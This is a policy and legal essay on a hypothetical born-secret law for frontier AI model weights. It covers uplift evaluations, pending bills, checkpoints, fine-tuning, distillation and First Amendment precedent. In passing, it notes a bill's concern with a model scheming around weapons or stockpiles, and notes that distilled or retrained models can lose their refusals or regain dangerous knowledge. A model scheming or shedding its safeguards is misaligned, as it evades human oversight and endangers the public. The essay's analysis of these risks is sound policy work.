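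Developers' published tests suggest that the danger often lies in the general help a model gives rather than in any particular fact or combination of facts. Anthropic had experts rate the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of three chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on a defensive problem, designing crop resistance to an engineered fungus, teams that included general microbiologists used the model to perform nearly as well as teams with plant disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without it. The model gave these people time and patient, broadly informed help, neither of which is data in the sense of the Atomic Energy Act.

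A rule for chemical and biological uplift would therefore have to define a level of ability, and measuring ability takes more judgement than recognising a bomb blueprint. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked PhD-level experts to use the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds it had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The experts averaged 6.6, so the change did not affect the result, but an average of 3 would have been a warning sign under the old threshold and not under the new one.

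## What would a born-secret law for model weights contain?

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. A law that classified the model's weights would confine the file to guarded sites and cleared staff. A law that classified AI research would bar the engineers from publishing or teaching their methods. A law that required official permission to sell the model or post it online would make nothing secret, so the company could keep the weights on an ordinary server and let any employee copy them. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often don't distinguish between these three kinds of law.

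Legislators have mostly proposed approval before release. The first pillar of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley is a licensing regime under an independent body, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models. The Trump administration has its own unpublished AI framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system.

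None of these proposals or the bills compared below would make weights Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that some weights may already be Restricted Data under the 1954 Act, but they did not draft a new law. Anyone drafting a born-secret law for weights would have to draw on the Atomic Energy Act and parts of bills that serve other purposes.

### Classifying AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher set out the case for classifying research, although they do not say that it should take priority over other policies. Researchers would publish sensitive findings only after the government had declassified them. They pair this with a requirement that officials approve models before release. They write that if chips are the fissile material of the future, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear ...", and they argue that approval alone would not be enough because anyone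 who learns the methods can build another model.

The precedent Mark and Scher cite begins in 1940, before the Atomic Energy Act, when Leo Szilard and other physicists started to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One reported how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. This supports secrecy, though the physicists acted voluntarily and were also lucky that the Germans made a mistake. Mark and Scher add that nine states now have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is widely reported to have one. They are careful about the cause, and say only that the success of born secrecy "may be indirect".

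Under one proposal, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Publishing that research would carry much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. The scheme is closer to ordinary classification without the requirement of government ownership. It is not quite a born-secret rule, because an agency would have to classify the research first.

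Mark and Scher have serious doubts about enforcement. A bomb requires materials that the public cannot buy, but people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on personal computers. They cite Jack Teixeira, a guardsman who leaked Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in Discord chat rooms in 2023. He went to prison, but the documents had already spread. A trial may also confirm the secret or reveal others, so officials often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly. Even Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for passing Israel documents that included Restricted Data, faced espionage charges but none under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher leave enforcement to "the continued efforts of the U.S. intelligence community", and they expect courts to treat research classification as a prior restraint.

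For weapons uplift, research also seems the wrong thing to classify. A better training method improves a model at chemistry, translation and tax law, so a rule that covered every method useful for a dangerous model would cover most of the field. It would also do nothing about weights that already exist. The weights of a large model are easier to control than a method, because a company can count, lock up and trace the files, whereas an engineer can explain a method in conversation.

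The best-known report of officials threatening to classify AI was also about research. In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Bari Weiss, on her podcast *Honestly*, about meetings with Biden administration officials in Washington that May. He said the officials expected a few large companies to run AI under close government control and advised him not to fund AI start-ups. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI is taught everywhere, he said, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to this mathematics if it had to.

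This is one participant's memory of private conversations, and he named none of the officials. The administration's published policy differed from what he described. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Officials also could not have carried out the threat without Congress, because existing secrecy law does not cover private research on AI methods.

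### What the bills take from the nuclear system

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models more advanced than any that then existed. Senator Reed's office announced the framework in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, which named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney turned the framework into a bill that December. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the bill's text under *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

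The bill resembles reactor licensing more than nuclear secrecy. A new office in the Commerce Department would design a test, and a developer would run it and send in the results. The office would then have 90 days to complete any review and could prohibit deployment, which includes posting the weights. It would have to give the developer an explanation and, on request, a second review. Blocking a model would not make it classified. On a strict reading, the bill might not cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratory, because the definition requires that the model be "accessible to users in the United States".

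Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would put the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear laboratories, in charge of evaluating AI models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the department would red-team models and arrange outside evaluations, and that the Energy Secretary would use the results to design a permanent system. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. That option resembles the 1946 Act, under which the government owned all fissionable material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the two senators defend this attention to extreme scenarios, while the White House warns that heavy regulation could slow innovation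 and help China.

Only the ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in 2026, uses the concept of Restricted Data. Under the bill, researchers at the national laboratories would test the largest models for nuclear risks and plan how to reduce them. According to Deseret News, what the bill counts as an "AI nuclear incident" includes help likely to serve the unlawful development of a nuclear weapon, loss of control of nuclear material, scheming by a model in connection with weapons or stockpiles, and generation of Restricted Data. The last item assumes that a model can produce Restricted Data from scratch, as Zhang and Henderson argue, but the bill treats this as an event to study. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described the testing as research and said that any guardrails were a matter for later.

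*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, borrows the most from how the government protects dangerous objects. Federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories would sort models into hazard levels, much as the department sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings, and test whether the safeguards could prevent theft and misuse. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability for concealing them.

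| Proposal | Models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations, and either general-purpose or designed for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work | Follow red-teaming and cybersecurity standards; test before deployment; obey a prohibition | Lapsed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Take part in the Energy Department's testing before deployment | Introduced September 2025 |
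| ATOMIC Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or a developer that has invested $2 billion in AI in five years | Undergo nuclear testing by the national laboratories | Introduced 2026 |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Set by hazard level; agencies would publish the levels within six months | Meet the safeguards for each level; admit federal examiners | Policy outline, November 2026 |

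Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI legislation.

All three bills use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough sign of danger. Developers can calculate that number before training begins, which makes it a convenient trigger for testing. It would work poorly as a trigger for secrecy because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model and cover a large, harmless one. The ATOMIC Act's investment test avoids part of this problem, but it would miss a small company with a specialised biological model.

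### Who decides how much uplift is too much?

Developers currently decide which model capabilities are dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they all use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one such policy. A company can revise its own threshold when its experts change their minds, as Anthropic did with its virus test in February 2026. Under a born-secret law, the same threshold would determine whether a model is a state secret, and no government would let the model's owner set it.

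Congress could write a phrase such as "serious uplift" into the statute without defining it further, as it did with "all data concerning" atomic weapons in 1946. But nobody can determine uplift by inspecting a file of weights, so an agency would have to develop tests for it.

Agencies write rules slowly. Mark and Scher estimate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, followed by 30 to 60 days for public comment (sometimes 180) and up to 90 more days for a review of the final version. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs a separate approval that can take 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps, but outside scientists would then lose their chance to point out that a test was badly designed before it was used to decide what is secret.

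Officials would also want to keep the details of the tests secret, because a good test for weapons uplift identifies the steps that stop people from making the weapon, which would help anyone trying to make it. Executive Order 14409 already relies on a classified capability threshold, but a company with no cleared staff cannot obey a rule it is not allowed to read. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier from the National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs, which suggests a workable division of labour. A statute could require a public description of each threshold, leave the detailed tests with cleared evaluators, and entitle the developer to a written answer by a deadline. Romney's 90 days would be too long for a training run that lasts a few months.

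### Novices and states

How much uplift a model provides depends on who is using it. Romney's bill would have measured uplift against "the ability of a person" to create a threat without such a model, but left open whether that person was a student or the head of a weapons laboratory. That choice affects which models become secret and whether secrecy would help.

A novice gains mostly from patient explanation and correction of mistakes, and much of what the novice needs to know is already published. A law that treated this help as secret would face the problem of classifying published biology. It would also require more protection than the threat warrants. A novice who relies on a company's chatbot has to get past its filters and monitoring, and is very unlikely to be able to steal the weights. The company can therefore remove most of the novice's opportunity by not publishing the weights,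 without getting security clearances for its employees.

A state weapons programme already has the textbooks, the trained staff and the laboratory. A model can help it much only by supplying something its own experts have failed to work out, and such knowledge resembles what Congress set out to protect in 1946. States can also recruit insiders and break into networks to steal the model, and the filters on the company's service do not apply to a stolen copy. Clearances and guarded buildings are defences against this kind of opponent.

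A good objection is that states can usually be deterred but a lone fanatic cannot. A model that brought a pandemic virus within reach of a few thousand graduate students might therefore be more dangerous than one that improved an existing state arsenal. That is a strong reason to prevent such a model's weights from being published, but a weaker reason to classify them, unless thieves are likely to pass them on. A hostile state with its own AI developers may also reach the same ability soon, in which case secrecy only delays it.

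A sensible statute would have two thresholds. If a model gave novices serious uplift, the law would bar publication of its weights and require good commercial security. The weights would become secret if the model gave serious uplift to an expert programme. Only cleared specialists could judge whether a model met this higher threshold, because others don't know what state programmes have achieved and where they are stuck.

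### When secrecy begins, and which copies inherit it

A born-secret law for model weights would have to apply before release. A spy can copy half-trained weights as easily as finished ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

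A true born-secret rule would apply from the moment the model became able to give serious uplift. Nobody would notice that moment, so a later test would show that the engineers had been breaking the rules for days or weeks. A statute could avoid this by adapting the Energy Department's approach, which presumes that new nuclear information is secret until officials decide whether it is. The statute could presume secrecy once a training run passed a set amount of computation or a warning score on a quick test, and punish people only for what they did after the presumption applied and they had notice of it.

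An exact copy of secret weights is as secret as the original, and so is a compressed copy, which stores each number less precisely, if it keeps the weapons capability. Fine-tuning, or brief extra training, changes the weights but usually preserves most of the model's knowledge. Romney's bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as its developer. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that would add the computation from any later substantial modification to the original total, so the count would not restart at zero for a fine-tuned version. A born-secret law should go further and presume that a fine-tuned copy is secret until cleared testers find otherwise, even if the company fine-tuned the model to remove dangerous knowledge, because further training can sometimes restore it.

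Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, is a harder case. The new model has its own weights and may contain none of the original numbers, yet it can acquire many of the original's skills. It may learn the original's chemistry without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and its developer may add data that the original never saw. Caprio was therefore too optimistic in telling Deseret News that testing the largest developers' models would effectively test smaller companies' models too. Caprio's reason was that many smaller companies train on the large models' answers.

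A law that classified every model derived from a secret one would cover a spelling checker trained on a secret model's essays. Classifying models only by their weapons capability would require officials to test every small model in the country. The best compromise is probably to require anyone who derives a model from a secret one to test it, and to classify it only if it has weapons capability. An outsider who distilled a model through its public service without knowing that the original was dangerous should not be punished for the resulting model.

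### How a model stops being secret

Congress could carry over section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs how data is declassified, with few changes. But nobody yet knows how to reliably remove the dangerous part of a model, so officials would usually have to declassify all of the weights or none.

A model would not become safe just by getting old. By 2036 nobody may want to pay for a model from 2026, but its advice on growing a virus will work as well as ever unless vaccines and screening have improved. The stronger reason to declassify it would be that other public models already give the same help. The law's definition of uplift would determine whether that reason counted. If the law compared a user who has the model with the same user equipped with everything else on the market, one foreign release of equal ability could end the secrecy of every similar American model at once.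 Romney's baseline was a person without access to any covered frontier model, so it would have stayed the same however many such models were in circulation.

Congress would do better to keep the fixed baseline for deciding what is dangerous and give officials a separate duty to release weights when secrecy no longer protects anything. Officials should review each model every year and whenever someone publishes a model of similar ability. A leak should start a review but should not decide its outcome, because the stolen copy may be in a single foreign laboratory, and declassification would give the weights to everyone else.

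### A test halfway through training

Suppose Congress has passed such a law, and a company begins a training run planned to last 100 days. It saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each day. On day 50, outside virologists with clearances test the latest checkpoint on a government computer system. They report serious uplift, having found that it can reliably solve a problem on which, to their knowledge, at least one state's weapons programme is stuck.

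The day 50 checkpoint is now secret, and so is every copy of it, including the automatic backup that a cloud company keeps in another state. The training run is still going, so the weights in the processors' memory change every few seconds, and each new version is also secret. Hundreds of technicians can enter the data centre, and none has a clearance, which would take months to obtain. The company has to pause the run, but it also needs legal permission to keep the weights while it finds a lawful place to store them. The Atomic Energy Act has no such grace period for private inventors, but a new law would need one.

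The company might prefer to delete the checkpoint and go back to an earlier one. The Atomic Energy Act would allow this, because its offence of destroying documents requires hostile intent. Deletion is also the most reliable protection against theft. But it would destroy perhaps $100 million of work and the evidence that officials need to check the finding. The statute should let the company delete the weights after it has notified the government and the testers have finished.

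The virologists also test several of the 49 older checkpoints and find that the ability appeared between day 44 and day 47. Under a strict rule, the weights became secret at some point in those three days. The day 44 checkpoint fails the test, so the rule doesn't cover it, yet anyone who has it along with the training data and code can reach the dangerous version in three days. A careful drafter would cover weights that a competent developer could bring over the threshold with little further training, and would have to define "little". Ten days' work on the company's own cluster might be a sensible limit. It would make every checkpoint from day 37 onwards secret and leave the earlier ones to ordinary commercial security.

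On day 43 the company had sent that day's checkpoint to government testers in London, which was legal at the time. The checkpoint is now secret and in a foreign country, though an allied one. The Atomic Energy Act bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except under agreements it authorises, so the US government would need a similar agreement with Britain or have to ask for the file back. Conner also asks whether the administration's unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

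The law should classify each kind of record from the training run separately. Transcripts of the virologists' sessions contain the answers that make the model dangerous, so they should be secret even if somebody deletes the weights. Logs of electricity use and processor faults reveal nothing about weapons. A graph of the daily biology score is harder to classify, because a rival could compare it with the schedule of training data and work out which data produced the jump. A law that covered only weights would leave the training data and code unclassified. If the drafter copied the phrase "all data concerning" from the Atomic Energy Act, they would be secret too, and the law would cover research as well as weights.

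Officials might want to classify the test result as well. The company then could not tell its investors why it had stopped an expensive run, or tell its other laboratories to look for the same problem. It would be better to leave the finding itself unclassified and classify the reasons for it. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the finding would know which company to steal from, but it could infer nearly as much from the sudden appearance of guards and the disappearance of a promised product.

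No employee can memorise the weights, which consist of billions of numbers, but people can remember what they learned from them. One virologist could write down the decisive step of the protocol from memory. She has a clearance and is used to keeping secrets. An engineer with no clearance read two of the model's answers on day 48, while fixing a fault, and understood enough to repeat the main idea. The government can ask him to sign a secrecy agreement, but it cannot make him forget, and he may be a foreign citizen who could never have received a clearance. A second engineer read no answers but knows that the biology score rose after her team added a certain collection of papers. If she joins a competitor, a law limited to weights and model outputs would let her use that knowledge there. A broader law would still apply to her in every later job.

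The company's staff had also used the day 48 checkpoint to write practice questions for a small model that helps customers with spreadsheets. Because of this ancestry, the company must have the small model tested. The testers find no uplift, so the company can keep selling it.

If the virologists had made a mistake, a second team might fail to reproduce their result on day 60. The weights would then never have been secret, and the company would have lost ten days because they were presumed secret. Its managers would have a reason to avoid testing during the next run, because under a law that bases secrecy on what a model can do, a company that doesn't test won't learn that it owns a secret. The statute would therefore have to require tests at fixed points in training and let the government choose the testers.

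## Would a born-secret law for AI survive in court?

If officials told a company that its new model was secret, the company could ask a judge to strike down the law, or it could announce a release date and let the government sue. Either way, the judge would have little precedent to rely on. Only one court has squarely ruled on born-secret information, in a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Courts have said more about whether computer files count as speech, but they disagree, and none of the leading cases concerned a model's weights.

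### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive* is a political magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, that had a circulation of about 40,000 in the 1970s. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy. Morland had been an Air Force captain, a commercial pilot and a carpenter, and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe how he spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and questioning officials. All four worked at Argonne National Laboratory, and the magazine had sent them a draft to check. They found serious technical errors and none of the sizes or proportions needed to build a weapon. A couple of the draft's design ideas were new to them, but they thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably reach the same ones.

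Another reader passed a draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who gave it to the Energy Department. On February 27, 1979, the editors also sent the department the article and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8 under section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

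The government's main claim was that much of the article had never been public. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, swore for the government that the public literature did not contain the design concepts Morland described. The government also argued more broadly that officials may classify public information if it becomes dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same facts, so it had no reason to believe that printing them would harm the country.

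In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not locate in public sources. Even where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill it took to pick out the relevant ones and guess correctly at the rest. As an example, he mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

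He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many good scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build one sooner. He counted 26 years since the first American test, and only five countries had the weapon. He thought a delay could matter a great deal, and that the public did not need construction details to debate nuclear policy.

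Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Before he ruled, Warren offered both sides mediation by a panel of five people with security clearances. He got the idea of an out-of-court settlement from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The offer did not lead to a settlement, and he issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

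The defence then discovered that the Los Alamos library had weapons reports on its open shelves, but in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. The magazine appealed. In September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, describing the bomb's design. The government dropped its case because it had no secret left to protect. The Seventh Circuit's order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, contains little more than the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* ran the article as its November cover story. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the injunction lasted about half a year and was the longest prior restraint on publication in American history.

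### The Pentagon Papers test

Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused, by six votes to three, to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In its brief unsigned opinion in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court said that the government bears a heavy burden when it seeks a prior restraint and had not met it. The test that lawyers quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat this as the holding of the whole Court, but Warren more accurately called it a test from two justices.

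Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, and his formal findings repeat its words, but the evidence he describes doesn't really fit them. He said the article "could" help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. A country that must build an industry before it can build a bomb is not an immediate danger, and nobody could say that any such country would surely try. Warren in effect let the size of the possible disaster make up for doubts about its probability. That is a sensible way to think about hydrogen bombs, but it is not Stewart's test, and a higher court might have rejected his reasoning on that ground.

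Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers in three ways. They described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment, and no statute had covered them. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, specifically forbade what the magazine planned to do. The last point matters most to anyone drafting a new law, because in 1971 Justices White and Thurgood Marshall had both stressed that Congress had never authorised such an injunction. A statute on model weights would answer that objection but would not resolve the First Amendment question. Warren added that he would have stopped the article even without a statute.

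Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still provides precedent for rulings on classification. The precedent is weak because it binds no other judge and no appeals court reviewed it. It also doesn't establish that Congress may make information secret just by defining it as secret, since Judge Warren found this particular article dangerous after reading it and the affidavits.

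A judge who followed him in an AI case would want the same kind of evidence about a particular model, so the government would have to show what that model supplies that a reader can't easily get elsewhere. Warren's remarks about skill would help the government, since the model does the selecting and guessing that Morland had to do himself, but only until several public models could do the same.

### Is computer code speech?

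Judge Warren did not have to decide whether a magazine article is speech, but a court would first have to decide whether a file of model weights is. The Pentagon Papers test applies only if the First Amendment covers the file. The government could still win under that test, but it would have to justify the restriction.

The older cases mostly arose from the 1990s dispute over exporting encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a government licence to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressed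 no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs, although Mark and Scher read the decision as denying it protection. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court said that what the code can do would matter in deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it, and it sent the case back for that decision without saying who should win.

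*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that classifying code as speech may do little to protect the speaker. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs, including its object code, was speech when one programmer showed it to another. It still upheld the order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs and not any idea it conveyed.

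The most important recent decision is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. The court disagreed and rejected *Junger*'s comparison of source code with a musical score, since nobody can use a score for a purely practical purpose. It held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use a law restricts communicates ideas. To decide that, the court said, judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code says, if anything. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or conveyed, so the court did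 not decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the test a new obstacle. Both descriptions are fair, because the court confirmed that code can be speech but required anyone who claims their code is speech to prove it.

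Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to choose between *Junger* and the Third Circuit. It argues that judges should treat code as they already treat threats and incitement, by recognizing it as speech first and then asking whether the government may punish it. It also reports that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within two weeks. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), shows that the justices asked New Jersey to respond and that the state filed its brief on November 25. By December 2 the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

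### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the fullest case that the First Amendment usually does not protect distributing weights. He prints the source code of a tiny model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at the weights. People use weights to run models on computers, not to communicate with each other.

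Mark and Scher agree, and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. Engineers write those algorithms in readable text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one.

The best argument on the other side starts from Rozenshtein's concession that the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, because players have a right to the game. The same may be true of a language model. The program in *Corley* unlocked discs and the New Jersey files made plastic pistols, but a language model produces sentences. If Congress bans weights because of what those sentences would say, it has arguably banned the sentences. A Lawfare article argues on similar grounds that laws aimed at large language models regulate pure speech and should face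 the strictest review.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) adds two doctrines that do not depend on anyone reading a model's weights. It argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and sets guardrails. The Supreme Court recognised such control in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) relies instead on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Court treated custom wedding websites as pure speech. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution of values, which makes it easier to describe a model as expressing its maker's views.

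Courts have been more cautious. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case concerned a teenager's death, and the judge was unwilling to end it on a theory no appeals court had adopted.

Rozenshtein answers the video game problem by arguing that most people use models through a company's service and don't need the weights. This is a good reply to someone who wants to download a model only to chat with it, but a weak one if the law also closes the service. It also overlooks researchers, who do need the weights. A university group might publish weights so that others can examine how a training method changed the network. *Corley* protected this kind of communication between specialists, even in object code, so the group would have an argument under the Third Circuit's test. A company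 that releases a model mainly to win customers would have a weaker argument.

The government would also have some trouble arguing consistently, and a judge would notice. It would want to argue that model weights contain weapons information so that a secrecy law covers them, but it would also argue that they are only a machine and convey nothing so that the First Amendment doesn't apply. Congress could avoid this conflict by leaving "data" out of the statute and defining a covered model by what someone can do with it. New Jersey did much the same when it defined the files its law covers by whether they can program a printer to make a gun.

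The weights of a commercial model probably count as mainly functional, but it would matter where the case is heard. *Junger* binds federal courts in Ohio but not in California, where several of the leading developers are based. *Bernstein* isn't binding there either, because the opinion was withdrawn. Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection.

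### Bans and permits

A classic prior restraint is an order not to publish, such as the one Warren issued. A licensing scheme requires people to get permission before they publish. Courts distrust both, but they sometimes accept a licensing scheme if the procedure is fair. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state censors. According to Mark and Scher, courts now expect clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

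How closely a judge examines the reasons for a rule depends on what the rule targets. Under strict scrutiny, a rule that singles out speech for its subject or message must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial relation to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect an approval scheme for models to involve both kinds of rule, because a test for bioweapons advice has to look at what the model writes.

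A born-secret law fits badly with *Freedman*. Under that decision, a censor must quickly grant the licence or go to court, so officials cannot block a film for long by doing nothing. Under a born-secret law, information is secret before any official has seen it, and it stays secret if officials do nothing. The presumption of secrecy would make the law workable during training, but it would therefore also be the law's weakest point once the company wanted to publish. A careful statute would let the presumption lapse after a fixed number of days unless the government went to court.

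*Publishing a paper.* A law that barred an engineer with no government contract from publishing a new training method would be a classic prior restraint on scientific writing. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It would rarely have that evidence, because a training method is several steps away from a weapon. Somebody would still have to obtain the chips and data, train a model, get useful answers from it and build the weapon. Warren's opinion would be of limited help to the government, because Morland's article described the bomb itself. A paper that printed a model's working protocol for a pandemic virus would be much closer to Morland's article, and a judge might well block it.

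A permit system would not help a general rule on research papers survive in court. The restricted categories would be hard to define clearly, and a journal would have to send thousands of papers to the censor so that it could block a few. The government can restrict publication more easily when the researcher has agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information.

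The government would have a much stronger case for restricting the release of weights. If the weights are not speech, neither doctrine applies. If they are, the government can argue, as it did successfully in *Corley*, that it objects to what the file does. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 case in which a trial judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. A ban on releasing the weights of all models above a certain size would cover many harmless models and might fail even intermediate scrutiny. A ban limited to weights that have failed a test, with a quick appeal, would probably survive.

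In case a court applies strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher rely heavily on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare this training to releasing a dangerous model, which would also add to the resources of violent people. But the charity wanted to work directly with named groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently about them. Someone who posts model weights publicly has no such tie to any terrorist. *Holder* is therefore good authority that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest, but weaker authority for a ban on general publication.

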